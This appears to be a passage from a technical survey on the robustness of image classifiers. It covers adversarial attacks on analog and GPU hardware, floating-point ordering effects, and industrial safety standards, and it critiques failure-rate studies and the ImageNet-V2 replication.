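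This is not a general rule, because crossbars made the network easier to attack in another of Roy and colleagues' tests. The attacker, who could not see the weights, trained three substitute networks on answers from the least exact crossbar and attacked those. With a budget of 4/255, the altered CIFAR-10 images reduced accuracy to 1.27% on that crossbar and to 1.45% and 1.95% on two others. The same method reduced accuracy to only 18.91% on digital hardware.

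The benefits of a noisy chip and adversarial training do not simply add together. Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021) found in *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars* that crossbar errors harm adversarially trained networks more than ordinary ones. On the less exact of two crossbars, adversarially trained networks lost an average of 10.3 points of clean accuracy, compared with 6.4 for ordinary networks. Under PGD, the crossbar helped only when the attack used a larger budget than the network had trained for. In those cases, it raised accuracy by 5 to 10 points against an attacker who knew nothing about the crossbar.

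### Would averaging help the attacker?

An attacker can reduce the effect of random noise by running each step many times and averaging the gradients. The random part of an average over K runs shrinks by a factor of √K, so 100 runs reduce it to a tenth. Athalye and colleagues used this method to break defences that randomly altered images.

The IBM experiment only partly tested whether an attacker can average out the noise. Estimating the weights from 2,000 inputs averages out much of the read noise, but the layer inputs and scores for each step came from a single noisy run. Lammie and colleagues describe no attack that averages gradients over repeated runs of the same image. Such an attack might succeed more often, so their result is an upper limit on the chip's robustness to an attacker with access.

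The Square and OnePixel attacks don't use gradients, so the chip's resistance to them can't be due to gradient masking alone. But both attacks compare scores to decide which changes to keep, and noise can hide a small improvement in a score. Averaging the scores over repeated runs would help the attacker here too.

Averaging can't remove the noise when the chip classifies the finished image. Suppose that without noise, the altered image gives a wrong class a lead of m over the correct one, and that noise changes this lead by a random amount with standard deviation s. As in the distance formula for noisy images, the correct label returns with probability Φ(−m/s). An attack that only just succeeds without noise (m = 0) fails half the time on the chip, while one with m = 2s fails 2.3% of the time. An attacker who averages can estimate m and increase it until noise rarely reverses the result,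 if the perturbation budget is large enough.

Averaging takes time. Each step of the attack depends on the result of the one before, and the conductances drift while the attacker waits. Averaging may also work less well than the theory suggests. *Decoupling the Dual Impact of NISQ Noise on Quantum Adversarial Robustness* compares attacks on quantum classifiers, which are noisy for different reasons than analog chips are. The success of the averaging attacks dipped at the noise level where ordinary PGD was most successful. Only a test on an analog chip can show how much averaging would help there.

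### GPUs that add in a different order

Digital chips have no analog noise, but they round. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216. Just above that, it can represent only every second one. The sum 16,777,216 + 1 therefore rounds back to 16,777,216, and the order of addition changes the result:

(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216

16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

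If a classifier answered "yes" above 16,777,217 and "no" below it, the order would decide the answer.

A GPU divides a long sum among many groups of threads. In some programs, each group adds its subtotal to a shared total as soon as it finishes, and the order in which they finish can vary. The same program can therefore give different results from one run to the next on the same processor, whereas Schlögl and colleagues found differences between processors.

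Software can prevent much of this variation by fixing the order of calculations. *DiFR* (2025) describes such software for language models, where the order often depends on how many requests a server is handling at once. The fix works when the model, software and chip all stay the same, but it can slow the model down. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) found that a fixed order slowed a graph neural network's inference on a GPU.

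### Predictions near a decision boundary

Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, measured how close an input must be to a decision boundary for the order of addition to change its class. They used a linear classifier that multiplies 1,000 inputs by 1,000 weights, adds the products and checks whether the sum is at least zero. They chose inputs for which the exact sum is zero.

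In 1,000 identical runs on an NVIDIA H100, the computed sum varied by up to 0.9 billionths in either direction. It varied by up to 3 billionths when the researchers simulated adding the numbers in 1,000 different orders. As they moved the input away from the boundary in tiny steps, the class stopped changing at a distance of 0.7 billionths in the real runs and 2.4 billionths in the simulation. The paper gives the number format as 64-bit, but variations of this size are typical of 32-bit numbers, whose rounding errors are about 500 million times as large.

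An attacker can influence the order of addition without changing the input. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran matrix multiplications on the same GPU as the classifier and searched for the matrix size that most often produced the class they wanted. With that size, inputs close enough to the boundary received that class in at least 82.7% of runs. At 2.4 billionths from the boundary, the attack no longer worked. In separate tests, running other workloads and dividing a GPU among several users changed the order of addition, while limiting electrical power made little difference.

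To see how this affects robustness tests, the researchers trained 100 copies of a graph neural network, which classifies items by their links to other items. They attacked the copies' inputs in the usual ways and ran the copies with a fixed order, with the GPU's normal varying order, and with the extra workload. They also used an optimisation program to search for the most harmful order. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of 500.

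| Attack on the input (size) | Fixed order | Varying order | Extra workload | Worst order found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 405 | 405 | 403 | 402 |
| FGSM (0.1) | 340 | 340 | 328 | 321 |
| PGD (0.001) | 348 | 348 | 348 | 348 |
| PGD (0.01) | 326 | 326 | 313 | 309 |
| Aimed at the nearest boundary (0.01) | 316 | 316 | 303 | 298 |

The varying order made no difference to these averages, even though the researchers ran every input 10,000 times and counted it as wrong if any run was wrong. Only the deliberate workload and the worst-case search lowered the results. Attacked inputs were often more vulnerable than unaltered ones, presumably because an attack moves them towards a boundary. But this extra vulnerability did not grow steadily with attack size, and the paper does not explain why it disappeared in cases such as PGD at 0.001.

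The paper states that robustness tests may overestimate accuracy by up to 4.6%, and refers to the last row of the table for the workload attack. In that row, the number of correct answers out of 500 falls by 13, which is 2.6 percentage points, or 4.1% of the 316 correct answers. The input attack had already caused a much larger drop, from 405 correct answers to 316.

The effect is probably even smaller for image classifiers, though the study did not test any. Graph network layers add values in a varying order by default. The attacker also needs access to the same GPU, as in a Rowhammer attack on a graphics card, and must then search for a workload that works.

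### When the software or the chip changes

Comparing answers one by one is a better check for small numerical differences than comparing overall accuracy, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) found that the overall accuracy of language models hardly changed while their individual answers varied with the GPU, the number format and the batch size.

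Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2022) tested four ImageNet classifiers on 5,500 images in *Exploring Effects of Computational Parameter Changes to Image Recognition Systems*. No labels changed when they switched between four very different GPUs or between three levels of compiler optimisation, one of which permits less exact arithmetic. With no changes among 5,500 images, the true rate of label changes for any one model and switch is probably below 0.06%.

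Other software changes had far larger effects. The study reports that versions of the same classifier from two software frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow, disagreed on up to 57% of images. The versions had the same design but were trained separately, so they were different models. Even so, their stated error rates of 27.8% and 28.1% allow them to disagree on at most 55.9% of images, because two models can disagree only where at least one is wrong. At least one version must therefore have been less accurate in the experiment than stated, perhaps because the program prepared the images incorrectly.

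Converting a ResNet101 from PyTorch to TensorFlow Lite, a version of TensorFlow for small devices, changed 37% of its predicted labels, although conversion should leave a model's answers almost unchanged. Rounding is an implausible cause, because four different GPUs agreed on every label. A fault in the conversion is more likely, and it would affect every device that runs the converted model.

Object detectors are more sensitive to rounding than classifiers because of their last processing step. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes, then keeps the box with the highest score, discards every box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Suppose box B overlaps both A and C, but A and C do not overlap. If A scores 0.800001, B 0.800000 and C 0.7, the detector keeps A, discards B and keeps C, so it reports two objects. If rounding puts B just ahead of A, the detector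 keeps B and discards A and C, so it reports only one object.

Li (2025), in *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning*, observed this kind of change after running each of 19 classifiers, detectors and segmentation models on a CPU, on a GPU and in a compiled version. In one detector, the raw outputs differed by less than 0.00001, but the boxes came out in a different order and the final detections changed.

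Overall, 484 of 672 comparisons passed. With the strictest tolerance, 48 of 168 comparisons failed, and with a tolerance 1,000 times as large, 44 still did. Li attributes most failures to small numerical differences, but most must have had other causes, such as operations that the compiled version did not support.

Sorting the boxes by score and then by position made the detections agree again in Li's example. This gives boxes with exactly equal scores a consistent order. If rounding makes the scores differ slightly between chips, the sort can still order the boxes differently.

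## Testing image classifiers against industrial safety limits

Safety standards limit how often dangerous failures may happen, in some cases to one in 100 million hours. Vision researchers instead report the share of test images that a model labels correctly. Meyers (2025) tried to connect the two measures in the doctoral thesis *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Its first paper, published in 2023 with Tommy Löfstedt and Erik Elmroth, uses adversarial attacks to estimate an upper limit on a classifier's failure rate in use. The three researchers concluded that every model and defence they tested misses the safety limits by several orders of magnitude.

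### What the standards limit

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems. It applies to safety functions, such as stopping a press when somebody reaches into it. Each function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, depending on how much risk it has to remove. If the function works continuously, the limit is a number of dangerous failures per hour. If it has to act at most once a year, the limit is a probability of failing on each occasion. The hourly limits in the table come from *IEC 61508:2010*, an online summary of the standard, and the others come from Pepperl+Fuchs, a manufacturer of industrial sensors.

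| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures per demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

ISO 26262 adapts this standard to road vehicles. Engineers choose a level from A to D based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. According to Texas Instruments (2020), the limit for random hardware failures is 100 FIT at levels B and C and 10 FIT at level D. Level D also requires the design to prevent at least 99% of single faults from causing danger directly. If the safety-related circuits have 1,000 faults per billion hours, the remaining 1% is 10 FIT, which equals the level D limit.

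The FIT limits apply only to faults that occur by chance during the life of the hardware, such as a flipped bit or a worn-out circuit. Model Engineering Solutions' *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods* contrasts these with systematic failures, such as programming errors, which have a definite cause and disappear only when engineers change the design, the manufacturing or the operating procedures. For systematic failures, ISO 26262 prescribes how engineers should work and sets no permitted rate. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), a review for the US government, suggests rating software risks by severity alone when no valid failure probability is available.

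ISO 26262 does not address the "nominal performance" of electronic systems (ISO, 2011), so its 10 FIT limit does not apply to a classifier's ordinary mistakes. For example, a network that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow while running exactly as specified has no hardware fault. Other road vehicle standards cover nominal performance.

| Standard | Subject | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electronics and software | A particle flips a bit and the label changes |
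| ISO 21448 | Hazards from systems that work as designed, and foreseeable misuse | A cruise control ignores stationary cars at high speed |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity | An attacker rewrites a model's weights |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components | The training data lack a type of road user |

None of the four standards sets a maximum number of misclassifications per hour. Under ISO 21448, manufacturers choose their own acceptance criteria and must justify them. The 10 FIT limit is still a useful comparison, because a collision is equally harmful whether a particle strike or a poorly trained model caused it.

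### How little a perfect score proves

Suppose a classifier mislabels a share p of all images. The probability that it labels n independently chosen images correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

The table applies this rule to a camera that delivers 30 frames per second, treating every frame as an independent image.

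| Images tested without an error | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors per hour at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 3,240 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 32 |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 6.5 |
| 1 billion | 0.0000003% | 0.0003 |

A classifier with a perfect score on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images could therefore still make 6 errors per 100,000 images, or about 6.5 an hour. That is 650 million times the 10 FIT limit. Even after a billion images without an error, its error rate could still be about 32,000 times the limit.

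The same rule applies to hours instead of images. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in 100 million hours, testers need about 300 million hours without a failure. One car would have to drive day and night for 34,000 years. A million cars driving an hour a day would need 300 days, and by then the manufacturer would probably have changed the software. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 474 million hours.

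Real classifiers don't get perfect scores on ImageNet, so testing them on it can't prove such a low error rate. The rule matters more for the few tasks where a model seems nearly flawless.

### From wrong labels to dangerous failures

The IEC 61508 limits apply to failures of the whole safety function, such as a failure to brake for a pedestrian. A rate of 6.5 wrong labels an hour does not mean 6.5 dangerous failures an hour, because many wrong labels would not affect braking and a tracker can keep following an object through a short gap in detection.

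As with missed stop signs, the effect of tracking depends on whether errors cluster in time. At 6 errors per 100,000 frames, six consecutive errors occur about 5 × 10⁻²¹ times an hour if errors are independent, but about once an hour if they always come in runs of six. ImageNet consists of unrelated photographs, so it can't be used to measure whether errors cluster in time.

Meyers and two co-authors avoid the problem by assuming that each component must meet the safety limit on its own, so a manufacturer could not rely on a tracker, a second sensor or an attack detector to compensate for a weak classifier. But the standards allow for redundancy. According to Pilz's *IEC 62061*, which summarises a related standard for machinery, hardware in which between 60% and 90% of failures are safe can reach SIL 1 by itself, SIL 2 if the system tolerates one fault and SIL 3 if it tolerates two.

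Redundancy also makes testing easier. If two independent systems each fail in one hour out of 10,000, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours, which is the 10 FIT limit. Testers can show a rate of one in 10,000 with about 30,000 hours of driving per system. Independence is harder to establish. If 1% of one system's failures have a cause that also disables the other, the joint rate is at least one in a million hours, 100 times the limit. For example, a camera and a radar may both miss the same stationary car at night. At one failure per 10,000 hours, 30,000 hours of driving would include only about three failures of each system, too few to measure how often they coincide.

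### Counting errors per second of computing time

The three researchers wanted to avoid enormous test sets. By their estimate, checking accuracy directly would take between ten million and a trillion images for every software change. They replaced the error rate per image with a failure rate per second:

failure rate = number of wrong labels ÷ computing time.

For unaltered images, the denominator is the time the model takes to classify them, while for attacked images Meyers uses the time the attack takes to produce them. Dust, lens flare, rain and failing sensors all disturb images, and an adversarial attack searches for the worst possible disturbance. Meyers therefore argues that the failure rate in use should lie between the rates on unaltered and attacked images, and that 100 attacked images would be enough to estimate the upper end.

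The researchers tested this on two small datasets, using a simple network for MNIST's handwritten digits and a modified ResNet for CIFAR-10. Both networks came from public robustness challenges set up by Mądry's group. The researchers trained a model for each setting of each defence and measured its clean accuracy on 10,000 images. Then they ran eight attacks on the same 100 images, with at most ten iterations per attack.

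The attacks differed in how much they knew about the model:

- FGSM, PGD and an attack by Carlini and Wagner follow the gradient.
- DeepFool looks for the nearest class boundary, using a linear approximation of the model.
- Two search methods alter either a few pixels or all pixels slightly.
- Adversarial Patch covers part of every image with the same pattern.
- HopSkipJump sees only the predicted label and feels its way along the boundary.

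Most of the defences were changes to the inputs or outputs that required little computation. Some added random noise to the training images or to the scores, others reduced the precision of either, and one smoothed the images. Another returned no answer unless the model's confidence was above 50%.

Every defence lowered accuracy on unaltered images, and none helped against all eight attacks. DeepFool fooled the CIFAR-10 model on about 80% of images. HopSkipJump was roughly as effective as the attacks that had access to the model's internals. The confidence threshold gave the best accuracy, but only because the calculation excluded images the model left unlabelled. Even with those images excluded, the defended model failed more often per second than the undefended one.

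They estimated failure rates of about 0.0001 to 0.1 per second for MNIST and about 0.0001 to 100 per second for CIFAR-10. Because the strictest limits in the standards are below a trillionth of a failure per second, they judged every configuration unfit for safety-critical use.

### Slips in the units

The stated safety limits contain several mistakes. The study's table lists limits in failures per second for both modes of operation. For continuous operation, the values are about right but nearly three times too strict, because they correspond to the hourly limits divided by 10,000 instead of 3,600. For operation on demand, the table repeats the hourly limits and labels them as limits per second. The real limits per demand are 10,000 times as high and have no unit of time. The introduction to the thesis gives the hourly figures as limits per *year*, which would make them 8,760 times as strict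 as the hourly limits in IEC 61508.

The paper also describes SIL 1 and SIL 2 as generally unacceptable, but these are normal requirements for less dangerous functions, and most safety functions on machinery are SIL 2. The mistake probably comes from confusing the levels with risk classes, where class I is the unacceptable one.

The lower end of the measured range looks wrong too. The MNIST model labelled 99.96% of 10,000 digits correctly, so it made four mistakes. At 0.0001 mistakes per second, classifying the digits would have taken 40,000 seconds, or 11 hours, but a data-centre GPU like the one in the experiment does this in seconds. The reported rate is close to the share of images the model got wrong (0.0004), so the researchers may have treated a share of images as a rate per second. They also report 99.83% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas ordinary ResNets in other studies reach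 95% to 96%. The 99.83% may be accuracy on the training images.

Correcting these slips would not bring the models within the limits, which they miss by many orders of magnitude. It matters more whether error rates in use could exceed the measured rates.

### Why computing time is the wrong denominator

In use, the camera determines how many images a model classifies per second. If the camera delivers 30 frames per second and the model mislabels 5% of them, the model makes 1.5 errors per second, whether the chip needs 1 or 20 milliseconds per frame. By the study's definition, the faster chip has a failure rate 20 times as high, although both chips give the same answers. The researchers noticed that more powerful hardware raises the rate and took this as evidence that the problem lies in the model, but it is equally good evidence that the rate partly measures the hardware.

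Dividing by attack time also breaks the upper limit. Suppose a model takes 1 millisecond per image and mislabels 5% of unaltered images. Its failure rate without an attack is 0.05 ÷ 0.001 = 50 per second. An attack step takes about three times as long as a prediction, so ten steps take 30 milliseconds. If the attack fools the model on every image, the failure rate under attack is 1 ÷ 0.03, or about 33 per second. The supposed upper limit is then lower than the supposed lower limit. They come out in the right order only if

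error under attack ÷ clean error > attack time per image ÷ prediction time per image.

With an attack that takes 30 times as long as a prediction, this is impossible for any model with a clean error above 3.3%.

Adversarial Patch poses a further difficulty because the attacker computes the patch once and can use it on any number of images. If the computation takes 10 seconds and the patch fools the model on every image, the failure rate is 10 failures per second for 100 images and 1,000 per second for 10,000, ignoring the time to paste the patch. The researchers themselves note that this rate would grow without limit as the number of images increased. The rate therefore depends on the size of the test as well as the model.

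The results favoured slower models. Several defences lowered the failure rate under attack by a few per cent, but the researchers found that this improvement came mostly from longer computing times rather than better accuracy, so adding a delay to the program would have had the same effect.

### Whether an attack gives an upper limit at all

The argument is more plausible if the failure rate is measured as a share of images. For a given set of images, no disturbance within the perturbation budget can cause more errors than the worst one. The adversarial error is then an upper limit, provided real disturbances stay within the budget and the attack finds the worst case.

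Real disturbances often exceed the 8/255 budget. Fog, glare or mud on the lens can change large areas of an image by far more. The defended CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench misclassify an average of about 47% of images under attack, whereas three adversarially trained models in Croce and colleagues' fog example misclassified 61% to 78%. An everyday disturbance can therefore cause more errors than the worst-case attack in a standard test.

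A much larger budget avoids this problem but makes the limit useless. The patches in the 2023 study covered between 3% and 100% of the image. When a patch covers the whole image, neither a model nor a person can recognise the original object. An error rate of 100% is then a valid upper limit for every classifier.

The attacks also did not reliably find the worst case. They ran for at most ten iterations, far fewer than AutoAttack uses. The three researchers acknowledge that their attacks underestimate the failure rate, which makes the models look better than they are, and say that this strengthens their conclusion. But approving a model requires an upper limit on its failure rate, which an underestimate can't provide. The sample is also too small to set one. Even if every attack had failed on all 100 images, the 3/n rule would still allow a success rate of up to 3%.

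Showing that a classifier is unsafe without an attacker requires a *lower* limit on its dangerous failures in normal use. A high upper limit is not grounds for rejecting the model, because the true rate may still be low. Errors on clean images are a better starting point, and most image datasets yield plenty of them, but testers still have to find out how many cause the whole system to fail.

The procedure can still be useful for quickly comparing two versions of a model, if both run on the same hardware, are tested against the same attacks and are scored by errors per image. The researchers similarly suggest using it like a unit test, a small automatic check that programmers run after every change.

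### Survival times

Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) modeled the failure rate with survival analysis in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*. Medical researchers use this method to study how long patients live after a treatment, and engineers use it to study how long parts last. In this model, the "lifetime" T is the computing time until an attack produces a wrong label, and the survival function S(t) is the probability that the classifier has not yet failed at time t.

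The version they used, an accelerated failure time model, assumes that each property of the classifier or the attack stretches or shrinks the time scale:

S(t) = S₀(t/φ), where φ = exp(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … ).

S₀ is the survival function of a reference case, the x values are properties such as the number of layers, and the θ values are their estimated effects. If adding 50 layers contributes 0.69 to the exponent, φ doubles because exp(0.69) ≈ 2, so the classifier survives twice as long on average.

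The researchers trained ResNets with 18 to 152 layers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with four of the earlier defences, and ran six attacks on 100 images at a time. This gave tens of thousands of experiments. The best-fitting model correctly ranked about 92% of pairs of cases by survival time, both on new cases and on those used to fit it. Some of this success is probably automatic, because an attack consists of repeated runs of the classifier and the analysis includes the time each run takes.

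Deeper networks survived longer, mainly because they took longer to compute each answer, and depth itself added little. Including prediction time separately improves on the 2023 study because it helps distinguish a robust model from a slow one. The distinction can't be very sharp, though, because deeper ResNets are nearly always slower. A later paper in Meyers's thesis reports that cheap 8-bit graphics cards produced more robust models than 32-bit cards. That result also needs to be checked for the effect of prediction time, since a slower card would lengthen survival by itself.

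The 2024 paper also proposes a score for rejecting models early:

score = training time per image ÷ expected survival time.

If the score exceeds 1, an attacker spends less time per image than the developer spent on training, and the researchers call the model broken. The idea comes from cryptography, where a cipher counts as broken if an attack takes little enough computation. For example, a model that trained for one hour on 48,000 images used 0.075 seconds per image. If an attack takes 0.05 seconds per image, the score is 1.5 and the model is broken. If the developer stops training after half an hour and the attack still takes 0.05 seconds, the score is 0.75 and the model passes, although it is no more robust.

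The smallest ResNet tended to do best on this score, and every configuration did very badly against FGSM and PGD. The largest changes to the images were up to one standard deviation of the data, about 60/255 for CIFAR-10, which is several times the usual budget of 8/255. The researchers also left out adversarial training because it takes so long. They argue that even a defence that stopped 99% of attacks would improve the score only about a hundredfold. That may be true of the score, but the omission means the experiments provide little evidence about the one type of defence that has held up under strong attacks. They also provide no evidence about failures per hour on a road, where the computation an attack requires matters only if somebody attacks.

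### From a benchmark to new photographs

The 3/n rule assumes that the test images are a random sample of what the model will meet in use. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested a much milder version of this assumption in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected the 10,000 images of ImageNet-V2 by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. If the new images had been equivalent to the old ones, accuracy would have changed only by chance, but it fell by 11 to 14 percentage points.

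The models ranked almost the same on the new images as on the old ones, and each point of accuracy gained on the old set came with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new set. This is evidence against the suspicion that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the quirks of one test set, because the newest models should then have lost the most accuracy.

Much of the drop came from how the team selected the images. Crowd workers judged whether each candidate photograph showed its class, and the team chose images for the main version of ImageNet-V2 to match the originals in the share of workers who said yes. In another version, the team used the photographs with the highest agreement, and average accuracy rose by about two points. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later showed that random variation in the workers' votes had made the main version harder than intended (*Identifying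 Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020). After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Anzaku and colleagues found that images with several valid labels were more common in ImageNet-V2, which may account for part of the rest.

The gap persists in current models, though it is smaller. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that DINOv3, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 score seven to eight points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on the original validation images. This means they make over 50% more errors on photographs that most people would consider the same kind of picture. Model rankings are less stable when the images differ more, as the results on LAION-C's unfamiliar distortions showed.

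A benchmark that ranks classifiers consistently may be good enough for choosing between two of them. But a safety limit applies to the absolute error rate, and when that rate is very low, it depends mostly on situations missing from the test set. Suppose a model classifies every benchmark image correctly but always fails on images of low sun on a wet road, which the benchmark lacks. If one frame in a million shows these conditions, then at 30 frames per second the model makes an error about every nine hours, which is about ten million times as often as a limit of 10 FIT allows.
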